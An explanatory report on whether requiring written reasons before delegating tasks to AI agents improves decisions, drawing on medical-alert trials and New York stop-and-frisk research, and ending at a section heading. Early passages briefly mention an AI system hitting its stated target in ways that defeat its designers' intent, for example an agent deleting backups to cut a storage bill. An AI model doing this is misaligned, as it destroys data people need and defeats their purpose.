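# Does making people state their reasons before delegating to AI improve decisions?

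## What it means to require reasons before a decision

A reason requirement is a rule that a person must write down their reasons before making a decision, or as a condition of making it. Governments use such rules widely. In the United States, a federal agency that issues a regulation must publish a statement of its basis and purpose, and a court can strike the regulation down if the reasons are inadequate. Judges explain their rulings to the parties, to higher courts and to the public. The text written to meet a reason requirement is called a rationale. Some rationales are boilerplate, which is wording so standard that it would fit many different decisions and gives the reader no information about the one being explained.

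The same kind of rule could apply to delegation, which means handing a task or decision to someone or something else. People increasingly delegate to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over several steps with little human involvement. It is an open question whether people would delegate more wisely, and give agents better instructions, if they first had to write down their reasons.

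Legal scholars often use the broader term "reason-giving", which Deeks, in *Secret Reason-Giving*, applies to any justification that accompanies a legal or policy decision, whether a statute, formal guidance or informal practice calls for it. A reason requirement is narrower because it involves a rule and a written text. It also differs from an approval rule, under which somebody else has to agree before the person can go ahead, although institutions often impose both at once. Unlike "explainable AI", in which the system gives the person reasons for its advice, a reason requirement makes the person do the explaining.

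### What the person has to explain

Suppose a manager tells an AI agent to cut the company's cloud-storage bill, the charge for keeping files on a provider's computers. An instruction to "give a reason" doesn't specify what the manager has to explain, and it could mean at least three things.

One question is why anybody should act at all. The bill may be too small to bother with, or it may be growing only because the business is growing. The manager would face the same question if they gave the job to an engineer.

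Another question is why the task should go to an AI. A useful answer compares the agent with the alternatives, such as the engineer or an automatic expiry date on old files. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegation transfers authority and responsibility along with the work, and they list features of a task that should affect the choice. For storage, it matters a great deal how easily someone can check the result and whether anyone can undo it. Deleting a database is one of their examples of an irreversible task, while flagging a database entry is a reversible one. Asking an agent to list old files for an engineer to look at is therefore a very different delegation from asking it to delete them, even if the manager would describe both as "cutting the bill".

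Finally, the manager could have to explain the objective, which is the result the agent should bring about. The purpose is the reason the person wants that result. If the objective is to lower the bill, the manager's purpose is presumably to stop paying for files that nobody needs, but an agent could also lower the bill by deleting the backups. Tomašev and colleagues describe the general problem, familiar from AI training, of a system that does very well on its stated target in ways that defeat what its designers intended. Writing the purpose next to the objective at least gives the manager a chance to notice that the agent could achieve one without serving the other.

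If a form has a single box marked "Reason", people will probably answer whichever question about the decision is easiest. "To reduce costs" would be accepted on most such forms, but it restates the objective and doesn't explain why an AI agent was chosen.

### Four ways a requirement could change a decision

If a company adopts the rule and its managers start to delegate better, several mechanisms could be responsible. How the rule should be written depends on which ones are.

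Having to write down reasons may make a person think more carefully. They may take longer over the choice, ask for advice, or discover that their case is weak. Deeks mentions that judges sometimes say "it won't write" about an opinion that falls apart during drafting. If the extra thinking is what helps, a private note should work about as well as a public one, but the person has to write it before choosing. Someone who writes it afterwards is more likely to rationalise, finding reasons for a choice they already made on other grounds. More thinking also does not always improve decisions. *When does explicit justification impair decision making?* (McMackin and Slovic, 2000) reports a laboratory study in which explicit reasoning improved people's performance on an analytic task but worsened their judgement on an intuitive one. Deciding whether an agent should delete old files seems closer to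 the analytic task, because it involves comparing sums and tracing consequences, but this is a guess, since the study did not test that kind of decision.

Requiring reasons may instead affect a decision because the person expects someone to read them. Psychologists call the expectation of having to justify one's judgments to someone else accountability. In *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, Katz and Zamir (2025) distinguish it from the act of writing when they explain why written reasons might make judges more careful. If the effect depends on having a reader, private notes won't produce it. In experiments that Stiglitz reports in *Bureaucratic Reasoning*, having to give reasons strongly deterred people from abusing a position of trust, but principally when someone would review whether the reasons were reasonable. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*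 (2026) describes another way to separate the effect of writing from that of an audience. Some participants typed in their career goals directly, some answered five written questions first, and some discussed similar topics with an AI coach. The researchers measured progress about two weeks later and, as the title indicates, credit social accountability for the benefit of the AI's help. A reader can also distort what people write. Deeks cites work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock showing that people who know their audience's views tend to shift their reasons towards them, so a manager whose boss is keen on AI may produce reasons in favour of it.

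Another possibility is that the form is a nuisance and some people give up. If the effect comes only from the effort, any text box would produce it, and so would a page that loads slowly. The form would then deter good requests as much as bad ones, unless people with good reasons can fill it in faster. People also get round such requirements. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, tested six ways of making a chatbot more laborious to use, with 24 participants. One version required prompts of at least 20 words and rejected repeated sentences, a check added during development because the length limit alone was easy to bypass. All six versions increased workload, time and people's sense that the writing was their own. But extra effort was not enough to make the interaction productive; it mattered whether the effort went into the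 task or into satisfying the constraint.

The remaining mechanism helps people who read the reasons later, without changing the original decision. Deeks gives the example of a US president who sends troops to Mali to persuade the population to accept Western values. Commanders who know this will choose where and how to deploy differently from commanders who have only the order. In the storage case, an engineer who finds an archive missing six months later could check whether anyone meant to delete it. A study of only the manager's choices would not measure this benefit to readers. A recorded reason might also constrain the person who gave it, because a general reason implies some commitment to treat similar cases alike. Stack, in *Putting Agency Reason-Giving to the Test*, points out that Stiglitz's experiments did not examine whether people keep to such commitments.

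These mechanisms can operate together. What separates them is how each would respond to a change in the rule:

| Change to the rule | Thinking | Expected reader | Effort | Informing others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody will read the text | Gain stays | Gain disappears | Gain stays | Gain disappears |
| The person writes after deciding | Gain mostly disappears | Gain stays, if the person knew a reader was coming | Gain stays, if the person knew the form was coming | Gain stays |
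| The form takes as much effort but collects no reasons | Gain disappears | Gain disappears | Gain stays | Gain disappears |

### What counts as an improvement

"Improve" can mean making decisions more accurate, making them less biased by irrelevant features of a case, or reducing bad actions, such as deleting files that someone needed. A rule can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Under the definition used in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), people rely on AI appropriately when they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. One source of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid, or stop checking it, when it is wrong.

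Accuracy can rise without people getting better at recognizing when the AI is wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people judged used-car prices with the help of an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict, while others also saw its separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications. Those who saw the extra detail followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. They followed correct advice 74.7% of the time, compared with 69.8% for the other group, and overrode incorrect advice 35.8% of the time, compared with 41.9%.

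Accuracy still rose by about 2 percentage points overall because the AI was right three times out of four (three quarters of a 4.9-point gain minus one quarter of a 6.1-point loss). That increase was too small for the study to establish statistically. If the AI had been right only half the time and people had shifted by the same amounts, accuracy would have fallen by about 0.6 points. Mishra and colleagues gave people more information and did not ask them for reasons, but the same arithmetic applies to a reason requirement. If writing a rationale only made managers more willing to use a good AI agent, their results would improve without any improvement in their judgement.

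Counting actions has a similar problem. Suppose managers make 100 delegations a month, of which 90 save money and 10 cause accidents that destroy something useful. A tiresome form that stops half of them at random prevents 5 accidents and 45 successful delegations. The company has half as many accidents, but one delegation in ten still causes one, and the form benefits the company only if the average accident costs more than nine successful delegations save.

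A similar trade-off arose in US government purchasing. In *Empty Reasons?*, Stiglitz (2025) studied a programme for small businesses with disadvantaged owners. From March 2011, officials had to publish a justification if they wanted to award a contract worth over $20 million under the programme without competition. They put many more of these contracts out to competition, as Congress wanted, but they also seem to have awarded fewer contracts. Whether that was a loss depends on what the missing contracts would have delivered, which a count of contracts doesn't measure. In a draft of the paper, Stiglitz (2021) also found that firms in the Washington area became more likely to win awards, and suggests that such rules may favour firms with access to lawyers and other specialists in procedure.

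Stating reasons may also make a decision look better without improving it. According to Stack's summary of Stiglitz's later experiments, reasons made the public think better of a decision, especially one that looked dubious. Someone who reviews delegations by reading the rationales could be swayed in the same way.

### How researchers test such rules

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people by chance to work with or without the rule, so if the groups differ by more than luck could explain, the difference must come from the rule. A before-and-after study compares what people did before a rule began with what they did afterwards, and other changes in the same period can distort the comparison.

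Stiglitz strengthened a before-and-after comparison by also tracking the programme's smaller contracts, which remained exempt from the new requirement. If the economy or the political mood had changed officials' behaviour, the small contracts should have changed too. However, the published study found that sophisticated parties had sorted themselves around the $20 million threshold, presumably to avoid the requirement. Written justification, publication and an official's approval were also introduced at the same time, so the study is good evidence that the package changed behaviour, but much weaker evidence about which part did.

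Studies like this are rare because, as Stiglitz explains, courts and agencies already give reasons for nearly everything important, which leaves few decisions made without reasons for comparison. There is even less direct evidence on delegation to AI. Much of the research on people working with AI concerns advice, and *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) notes that handing over an entire task differs from taking advice because the system may also plan and act for the user. Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, proposes working rules for teams of people and AI systems that include recording what the team delegates and why, but leaves field testing to future work.

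The nearest experiment concerns writing. *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) tested 398 people who wrote about the four-day working week. One group could have a chatbot draft text from the start. A second group could only get coaching from the chatbot until their own draft contained a position and a supporting claim, and then it could draft text for them. A third, delayed group got the drafting feature at the same moment as matched writers in the coached group, regardless of what they had written, which helps to separate the effect of thinking first from the effect of waiting. Everyone then checked AI-written passages for errors. The people who had to state a position first finished faster than the delayed group and were about as accurate.

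That favours thinking, rather than delay alone, as the explanation, but the researchers recruited the delayed group separately instead of assigning people to it at random. A bigger limitation is that the experiment measured writing and checking, and nobody had to decide whether giving the work to an AI was a good idea or what the AI should aim for.

The more useful evidence therefore comes from people who had to justify decisions other than delegating to an AI agent: doctors prescribing antibiotics, police officers making stops, judges, government agencies, and software teams. How far their results apply to AI delegation depends largely on which mechanism produced them, since a company can copy a text box much more easily than it can copy a court of appeal.

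## Doctors who must justify an antibiotic prescription

The best experimental evidence for requiring reasons comes from a simple text box in which doctors justify antibiotic prescriptions. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for coughs, colds and other acute respiratory infections, although viruses cause the great majority of these and antibiotics don't work on viruses. Education, feedback and financial incentives had typically cut this prescribing by only about 10%. In *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, Persell, Friedberg and colleagues (2013) suspected that ignorance of the guidelines might not be the main problem. They designed a trial of three interventions meant to work on doctors who already know that the antibiotic won't help.

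### The trial in 47 practices

Meeker, Linder, Fox and colleagues published the results in *JAMA* in 2016 as *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*. The trial covered 248 clinicians, mostly doctors, in 47 practices around Boston and Los Angeles, and the interventions ran for 18 months.

The reason requirement was part of the electronic health record, the software in which doctors write notes and order drugs. If a clinician ordered an antibiotic for a patient with a condition such as a common cold, acute bronchitis or influenza, an alert appeared with a one-line summary of the guideline. A clinician who still wanted to prescribe had to tick a box and was asked to type a reason in their own words. Nobody had to approve the prescription. The alert included a notice that the reason would go into the patient's record, where other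 clinicians could see it. If the clinician typed nothing, the record showed the sentence "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". If the clinician cancelled the order, nothing was added to the record. The alert did not appear for patients with certain chronic illnesses, such as heart failure, to whom the guideline might not apply.

The other two interventions did not ask for reasons. "Suggested alternatives" showed the clinician a list of other treatments, partly because patients may be unhappy to leave without any prescription. "Peer comparison" was a regular email comparing the clinician's rate of unnecessary prescribing with that of the best 10% of colleagues. Its subject line stated whether the clinician was a "top performer".

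The researchers randomly assigned whole practices, so that colleagues in the same building would not be working under different rules. Each practice got one of the eight possible combinations of the three interventions, from none to all three. This factorial design let them estimate the effect of each intervention separately in a single trial. Every clinician, including those in the control practices, first took a short online course on the guidelines.

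The table gives the share of visits for these illnesses at which clinicians prescribed an antibiotic. Small discrepancies are due to rounding.

| Group | At the start | After 18 months | Fall (points) | Fall beyond the control group's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | 11.0 | – |
| Justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 18.1 | 7.0 |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 16.3 | 5.2 |
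| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 16.0 | 5.0 |

Prescribing fell by 18 percentage points in the practices with the justification prompt and by 11 points in the control practices, which had no prompt. The difference-in-differences estimate in the last column is the gap between these falls, 7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 9.1. Treating this gap as the effect of the prompt assumes that prescribing in the justification practices would otherwise have changed by as much as in the controls, which random assignment makes reasonable. So about 60% of the improvement in the justification group would probably have happened anyway. The effect of peer comparison was also statistically clear. The estimate for suggested alternatives was almost as large as the one for peer comparison, but too uncertain to establish an effect.

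Seven percentage points is still a large effect for a text box that doctors could leave empty. By the end of the trial, clinicians in the control practices prescribed unnecessary antibiotics about two and a half times as often as those who saw the prompt.

### A null pilot, and what happened after the prompts stopped

A small pilot of the same interventions did not find this benefit. Persell, Doctor and colleagues (2016), in *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, randomised 28 clinicians in one Chicago clinic. Among the 14 who got the justification prompt, unnecessary prescribing fell from 22.2% of visits to 4.7%. Among the other 14, some of whom got one of the other interventions, it fell from 29.4% to 5.9%. After adjustment for each clinician's earlier prescribing habits, the odds of prescribing were almost the same with the prompt as without it (odds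 ratio 0.98, where 1 means no difference). The confidence interval ran from 0.42 to 2.29, so the pilot was too small to rule out the prompt halving or doubling the odds.

Unnecessary prescribing fell much further in both groups of the pilot than among ten doctors in the same clinic who did not take part, whose rate fell only from 35.3% to 28.6%. The participants had taken the course, were receiving up to $300 a month, and knew that researchers were examining their prescriptions. Persell and colleagues think this knowledge may have outweighed everything else, through what is often called the Hawthorne effect. Prescribing also had little room to fall further, since even the four clinicians with no intervention finished the year at about 3%. People who volunteer for a study may be readier to change than people who decline, but the two sets of doctors' prescribing rates had not differed significantly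 the year before.

Fewer prescriptions would not be an improvement if patients who needed antibiotics went without them. The pilot team checked the records of patients who came back within 30 days with a bacterial infection and found eight who might have benefited from an antibiotic at the first visit. None of the eight died or had a long hospital stay, and they were spread evenly across the groups.

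The researchers in the main trial tracked prescribing for a year after the interventions ended. Unnecessary prescribing in the justification group rose from 6.1% to 10.2%, according to *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, a news report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. In the control group it fell from 14.2% to 11.8%. The gap shrank from 8.1 percentage points to 1.6 and was no longer statistically significant. Among clinicians who had received peer-comparison emails, the rate rose from 4.8% to 6.3%, still lower than in the control group. The researchers suggested that doctors quickly notice when an alert stops appearing, whereas the emails may have made careful prescribing part of how doctors saw themselves.

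The prompt seems to have mostly changed what doctors did while it was in place. If typing reasons had taught them to think differently about bronchitis, more of the improvement should have lasted after the prompt was removed.

### What the doctors typed

The evidence about what clinicians write comes from three later pilot studies, which used the same kind of prompt for other decisions. One was about opioid painkillers, another was about risky drugs or drug combinations in older patients, and the third was about two tests that older people often get without good reason. The third pilot prepared for a full trial called BEAGLE. *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions* (2022) analyzes 560 rationales that 50 primary care clinicians in Chicago typed during 2019.

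The rationales averaged 29 characters, or about five words, and the shortest had two characters. Many consisted of a diagnosis or symptom, such as "anxiety" or "acute pain". Others gave some context, for example that the patient had tried four other therapies or needed only a short course. Some mentioned a conversation with the patient, either in detail or with the single word "discussed". Some were boilerplate, most often a version of "benefits outweigh risk". One clinician typed only that they were covering for a colleague.

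Three physicians then rated the clinical appropriateness of each rationale on a nine-point scale. They placed 65% in the middle band, "uncertain". They had to discuss 70% of the texts before agreeing on a category, so even experts disagreed about what such brief notes implied.

An "uncertain" justification is not necessarily wrong, because the raters saw only the contents of the box and not the rest of the visit notes, where the doctor may have explained everything properly. A doctor who types "anxiety" may have excellent reasons or none, and someone reading only the box can't tell which. Most of these texts failed to make that clear, which is much of the point of a written reason.

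These are also the best evidence here on what doctors type when they override a drug alert, because the opioid and risky-drug prompts were drug alerts with a box for typing a reason. Doctors filled in the box for 76% of the opioid alerts and 42% of the risky-drug alerts. The analysis mentions an earlier review, by Joglekar and colleagues, of reasons for overriding an alert when giving a reason was optional and other clinicians could not see it. Both studies found that the typed reasons can be used to fix the alert, which has little to do with the doctor's decision. If doctors keep typing the same good reason, the designers can add it to the list of exemptions so that the alert no longer appears in those cases.

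### How behaviour can improve when the texts are poor

The rule produces a text only when a doctor prescribes. In the justification group of the 2016 trial, clinicians went from about 23 antibiotic prescriptions per 100 visits for respiratory infections to about 5. Each of those 5 left a rationale or a note that there was none. The 18 prescriptions that doctors no longer wrote, including about 7 attributable to the prompt, left no text. Someone who judged the rule by its texts would see only the prescriptions it had failed to prevent and any justified exceptions.

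The link between poor texts and better behaviour depends on combining separate studies, because the raters did not assess texts from the antibiotic trial. The two tests in the BEAGLE pilot allow a closer match, since the full trial used much the same prompts in the same health system. In that trial, reported in *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability*, Persell, Petito and colleagues (2024) randomised 60 practices with 371 clinicians. One prompt appeared when a clinician ordered a PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer, for a man of 76 or older with no history of the disease. Another appeared when a clinician ordered a urine test for a woman of 65 or older without specific symptoms. Clinicians in the control practices received only a short online course.

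Over 18 months the annual rate of PSA testing fell from 32.0 to 28.5 per 100 men in the practices with prompts, and rose from 28.2 to 32.4 in the others. The adjusted difference-in-differences was 8.7 fewer PSA tests per 100 men and, for urine tests without a recorded reason, 5.5 fewer per 100 women tested.

In the pilot, clinicians had typed a reason in response to only 21% of these overtesting alerts. The raters judged the resulting 38 texts appropriate more often than the opioid ones, so the main problem was how few there were. A rule can evidently reduce unnecessary tests even if doctors rarely type a reason.

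### Effort, reputation or a reminder

That makes it unlikely that the writing itself caused most of the effect. The timing also suggests this, because all these prompts appear after the doctor has started to place the order, so a doctor who types a reason is usually defending a choice already made. Doctors who know that the prompt is coming may think harder beforehand, but the texts give no evidence of it. Of the four possible mechanisms described earlier, effort and the expectation of a reader remain. The medical prompts also remind doctors of the guideline, which is another possible mechanism.

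Effort probably played a part, but it can't explain much alone. Typing five words takes a few seconds, and leaving the box blank takes less. The peer-comparison emails added no work to writing a prescription, yet they achieved nearly as much in the antibiotic trial. The list of suggested alternatives also interrupted doctors, but it had no clear benefit. Persell and colleagues did count effort among the reasons the prompt might work, as part of a broader argument about defaults. Doctors had needed no special explanation to depart from the guideline before the trial, whereas the prompt made following it the option that required nothing further.

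The antibiotic trial can't separate the effect of asking for a reason from the effect of the reminder, because the same alert did both. Clinicians in the control practices had seen the guidelines once, in the course, while those with the prompt saw the relevant guideline again each time they were about to go against it. Evidence on reminders without a request for reasons is mixed. Persell and colleagues describe a randomised trial by Ho and colleagues in which alerts that only stated the recommendations, including one on PSA screening, did not significantly reduce overuse. But they also cite a non-randomised study in the Los Angeles veterans' health system, where a plain recommendation against screening reduced PSA tests in men of 75 or older.

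An opioid trial comes closer to isolating the effect of the text box. Kraemer, Althouse and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians*, studied 22,616 patients at 48 clinics in Pennsylvania and Utah who had new back pain, headaches or similar complaints and had not received an opioid in the previous year. Every clinician who ordered an opioid saw a checklist of safer practices. Some clinics also had a text box for justifying the order, some received monthly emails comparing clinicians, and some had both. The control group saw the checklist too, so any effect of the box would be in addition to the checklist's.

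Clinicians prescribed an opioid to 4.2% of patients in the control group, 3.6% with the justification box, 2.6% with the emails and 1.9% with both. After adjustment, the odds of a prescription were 26% lower with the box, but this was not statistically significant, as the confidence interval ran from a 54% reduction to an 18% increase. The odds were 40% lower with the emails, which was statistically significant. But prescribing in the email practices was already lower before the first emails went out. Clinicians may have been anticipating the emails, or the practices may have differed from the start. The researchers could not obtain reliable data from before the trial to check.

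The box may have shown no effect because the trial was too weak to detect one. The researchers had planned for about 20% of patients to receive an opioid, but only 3.1% did, after years of other campaigns against opioid prescribing. Another possible explanation is that the doctors who still prescribed opioids had firm reasons. Clinicians continued with 88% of the orders that set off the alert, and Kraemer and colleagues suspect that most had made up their minds before they typed the order.

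The other reading is that the opioid trial's design removed much of the fear of looking careless, which may be what changes behaviour. In the antibiotic trial, leaving the box empty put an embarrassing sentence in the patient's record. In the opioid trial, the committees responsible for the health systems' software asked the researchers not to record directly that a clinician had given no justification, so a doctor could skip the box without leaving any visible sign.

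The BEAGLE alerts went in the opposite direction. HealthDay's *Doctor 'Alert' Warnings Helped One Health System Reduce Unnecessary Tests* quotes the one for PSA tests, which told doctors that no guideline recommended the test they were ordering. If they went ahead without a justification, "the unnecessary test will be noted on the health record". Another BEAGLE alert, about treating diabetes too aggressively in people aged 75 or older, warned of harms but did not ask for a written reason. It reduced overtreatment by only 1.4 per 100 patients, compared with 8.7 for PSA tests and 5.5 for urine tests. The contrast fits the reputation explanation, but taking a patient off an established drug is also harder than skipping a blood test. The diabetes alert also led to very high blood sugar in slightly more of the patients whose levels had been tightly controlled.

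Concern for reputation, combined with the reminder, therefore seems the best explanation for the prompts' effect. The evidence is indirect, because it comes from comparing trials that also differed in the drug, the wording of the alert and how much room there was for improvement. None of these trials tested the explanation directly by giving some doctors a box that colleagues could read and others an identical box that nobody could read. It's also unclear how often colleagues read the justifications. The possibility that they might could be enough to influence doctors, at least until doctors learn that nobody reads what they write.

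### Changing the diagnosis to avoid the prompt

The antibiotic alert depended on the diagnosis the doctor entered, so a doctor could avoid the alert by recording pneumonia instead of bronchitis. Unnecessary prescribing would then seem to fall even if patients were getting as many antibiotics as before.

In the pilot, Persell and colleagues checked whether doctors were avoiding the alert by recording different diagnoses. If they had been, the share of respiratory visits with diagnoses that don't call for antibiotics should have fallen, but it rose from 26.0% in the year before the trial to 28.7% during it. This is reassuring, but the check is imprecise because it pools all 28 clinicians, half of whom had no justification prompt. Visits with these diagnoses fell slightly among the clinicians who had the prompt, from 558 to 532, and rose from 293 to 357 among the others. All of that increase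 came from the four clinicians with no intervention, so the increase could easily be chance.

In the opioid trial, Kraemer and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may have changed their coding to avoid the alerts, which they had no way to test. This problem is clearest in the BEAGLE results for urine tests. The researchers counted a test as unnecessary if the record contained no code for a relevant symptom, so a doctor could improve on that measure by ordering fewer tests, or by ordering just as many but recording a symptom such as "urinary frequency". Persell and colleagues accept that better record-keeping may explain some of the effect. The total number of women who had a urinalysis also fell, but only by about 1 per 100, which suggests that much of the improvement came from better record-keeping.

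The results after BEAGLE ended are consistent with that. HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025) reports that PSA testing rose again in the year after the alerts stopped, much as antibiotic prescribing had, but the improvement in urine testing lasted. Doctors may simply have learned to enter the symptom code, a habit that takes almost no effort to keep and that had been the quickest way to dismiss the alert.

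## New York police officers who must explain a stop

In March 2013 the New York City Police Department (NYPD) ordered patrol officers to give their supervisors, at the end of every shift, a written account of why they had stopped each suspect. By contrast, the doctors in the antibiotic trial knew only that a colleague might see their reasons.

American law allows an officer to detain someone briefly on "reasonable suspicion" of a crime, which must be based on facts the officer can state. Lawyers call this a Terry stop, after the 1968 Supreme Court case that permitted it. Recorded stops in New York grew about sevenfold between 2002 and 2011, to nearly 700,000 a year. Many officers said their superiors punished them for making too few. About 90% of stops led to neither an arrest nor a summons, and about 90% of the people stopped were not white. By early 2013, *Floyd v. City of New York*, a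 lawsuit on behalf of people the police had stopped, was about to go to trial.

### Tick boxes and scripts of suspicion

Officers gave their reasons for a stop mostly by ticking boxes on a form. The boxes date from 2003, when the city and the plaintiffs in an earlier lawsuit agreed to replace written accounts with a list of reasons that courts would accept.

In *Following the Script*, Fagan and Geller (2015) analysed about 4.5 million of these forms from 2004 to 2012. They concluded that officers had come to share "scripts", stock accounts of suspicion that spread because they satisfied whoever checked the forms. Officers ticked the box for a high-crime area in 56% of stops. The group of reasons that included "furtive movements" appeared in about 40% of stops in 2004 and over 60% in 2011. Almost anything can count as a furtive movement. When a young man named Alvin Cruz asked officers in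 2010 why they had stopped him, one replied, on a secret recording, "Cause you keep looking back at us."

The best evidence that officers followed a script comes from comparing their reasons with crime statistics. Fagan and Geller sorted the city's precincts into five groups by crime rate. Officers were about as likely to tick "high crime area" in the safest fifth of precincts as in the most dangerous fifth. The pattern was similar in much smaller areas, which makes it less likely that officers in safe precincts just had one bad street in mind. The share of stops with a reason in the "other" boxes, which officers had to fill in by hand, also fell from nearly 30% to just under 20%.

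Fagan and Geller also tested whether the officers' reasons helped explain how many stops each precinct made, after accounting for its crime rate, population and number of officers. In five of their seven statistical models, the reasons added little. This test is less convincing, because a reason can be accurate for an individual stop without explaining why a precinct makes so many.

These scripts were ticks on a form from before the 2013 order, so they can't show whether the longer accounts that followed also became boilerplate. But they explain why the people suing the city wanted officers to write sentences again.

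### What the order changed

On 4 March 2013, the plaintiffs asked the court to require a written explanation of every stop. The next day, the NYPD's chief of patrol, James Hall, issued a memo requiring one. An officer who ticked "furtive movements" now had to describe the movements, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *NYPD Reveals Memo Revising Stop-and-Frisk Procedure* (2013), a statement by the plaintiffs' lawyers. The city seems to have been divided over the idea, since its lawyer mocked it when the trial opened about two weeks later, saying that officers join "to help people, not to be writers".

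The NYPD's patrol guide already required officers to record the details in their activity log, the notebook that each officer carries. Fractenberg (2013) reported in *Ray Kelly Says 'Nothing Nefarious' About Stop-and-Frisk Memo* that the police commissioner, Raymond Kelly, called the memo just a "reminder" to document stops better. But the memo also required officers to give a supervisor a photocopy of the log entry after each shift. One officer recalled that supervisors had previously looked at the log only if somebody made an allegation or the case went to court.

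So the main change was that someone now regularly read the officers' reasons. Writing them down may also have been new for some officers, because the plaintiffs argued that the department's own audits had found officers frequently ignoring the logbook rule. Officers wrote their reasons after the stop, and they had nothing to write if they let somebody walk past. The order was also a form of process accountability, in which people are judged on how they reached a decision, because it required officers to report what had made them suspicious rather than whether the suspicion proved correct.

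### Fewer weapon stops and a higher success rate

Mummolo (2018), in *Modern Police Tactics, Police-Citizen Interactions, and the Prospects for Reform*, studied the effect of the order using nearly 3.2 million stops recorded from 2008 to 2015. In about 830,000 of them, the officer suspected illegal weapon possession. Before the order, officers found a weapon, usually a knife, in around 3.5% of these stops, and this "hit rate" had been stable for years. The hit rate is an imperfect measure of whether stops are justified, since a stop can be lawful even if the officer finds no weapon, but officers can't easily fake finding one.

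The method is an interrupted time series, which looks for a sudden jump on the day a rule begins. In one version, Mummolo fitted this equation to the individual stops:

weapon = α + τ × memo + β₁ × days + β₂ × memo × days + error

Here "weapon" is 1 if the officer found a weapon and 0 otherwise, "memo" is 1 from 5 March 2013 onwards, and "days" counts the days before or after that date. The two β terms allow the hit rate to follow different trends before and after the order, and τ is the jump in the hit rate on the day of the order. Treating τ as the effect of the order requires assuming that nothing else that affects the hit rate changed abruptly that day.

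Mummolo's estimates of the jump run from 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on how the trends are modelled. The 5-point figure simply compares the average before the order with the average over the nearly three years after it. In that time, a judge ruled against the city in August 2013, and a new mayor and police commissioner took over. The New York Civil Liberties Union's *NYPD Stop-and-Frisk Activity in 2013* (2014) counts fewer than 13,000 recorded stops in the last quarter of 2013, out of 191,558 for the year. The lower estimates are therefore better evidence about the order itself. Even a 1-point rise would be large, because officers would find a weapon in about 4.5% of stops instead of 3.5%.

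When the order took effect, weapon stops fell by an estimated 31 to 121 a day, though the smallest estimates are not statistically significant. The number of stops that produced a weapon did not detectably change. At least in the short run, the order seems to have spared many people a pointless stop without much reducing the number of weapons found.

Mummolo also interviewed six officers by phone in early 2015. They didn't all agree, but several said the order had made them afraid of punishment. "They're really watching us now," one remembered thinking. Another said it forced officers to stay out of situations they would have got involved in a few years earlier. Stops likely to turn up a gun still appealed to them, because taking an illegal gun off the street brings prestige.

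Mummolo found no jump in weekly homicides when the order took effect, although some people blamed the decline in stops for a rise in violent crime. The year's homicide total stayed near its lowest level in decades, but it might have fallen further with more stops. Officers found fewer weapons in later months and years, possibly in part because of a delayed effect of the order.

Mummolo found no evidence that the order closed the racial gap in hit rates. Before the order, stops of white suspects were more likely to produce evidence than stops of others, which researchers have taken as a sign that officers stopped non-white people on weaker grounds. The hit rate may even have risen more for white suspects and in whiter neighbourhoods, but the estimates are too imprecise to tell.

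### Better judgement or just fewer stops

People can raise their success rate just by acting less often, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean they are reasoning better. Suppose officers make 1,000 stops for suspected weapons and find 35 weapons, a rate of 3.5%. If they skip the 300 stops they consider least promising, and none of those would have produced a weapon, the rate rises to 5%, even though the officers are no better at recognising who is armed.

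Abrams, Fang and Goonetilleke (2023), in *Do Cops Know Who to Stop?*, describe this with a simple model. An officer estimates the probability, q, that a person is carrying something illegal, and frisks the person only if

q > C + λ

where C is the effort of a frisk and λ is the value of the time it uses up, both measured against the benefit of a successful search. If frisking becomes more costly, the least suspicious people drop below the threshold and the average success rate goes up, even though the officer estimates q no better than before. This works only if officers have some idea of whom to frisk. If they chose at random, the success rate would stay the same.

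During the protests after a police officer killed George Floyd in May 2020, police stops of pedestrians fell by 44% in Chicago and 74% in Philadelphia, without any new rule about explaining stops. Abrams and colleagues compared the change in success rates with the change over the same weeks in earlier years. The share of pedestrian frisks that found a gun rose by 2.6 percentage points in Chicago, where the average had been 2.7%, and by 1.3 points in Philadelphia, about 70% of the average there. The study's eight estimates for the protest period covered guns and other contraband in pedestrian and vehicle searches. Seven showed increases, but only three were statistically significant.

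*Stop and Frisk Around the Country* (Abrams and Goonetilleke, 2025) gives partial support from a broader comparison of 16 American cities, including New York, from 2019 to 2023. As frisks became rarer, the success rate for guns rose in almost all the cities with suitable data, but the rate for all contraband, most of which is drugs, hardly changed. Abrams and Goonetilleke don't claim that the fall in frisks caused the rise.

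Weapon stops had already fallen sharply in 2012, possibly because supervisors were asking for fewer of them, but the hit rate stayed roughly flat. Mummolo takes this as evidence that letting officers make fewer stops would not have been enough without the new requirement. That seems right. The flat hit rate also fits poorly with the simple model, in which a general fall in stops should have raised it.

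One way to reconcile the two is that the order made weak stops in particular riskier. An officer who stopped someone for looking nervous has more to fear from a supervisor reading the notes than one who saw the outline of a gun, so officers would probably give up stops based on nervousness first. This requires no new insight. Some officers may also have started to think harder about their reasons, but there is no specific evidence of this, and the officers Mummolo interviewed talked mostly about being watched.

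### Stops that nobody recorded

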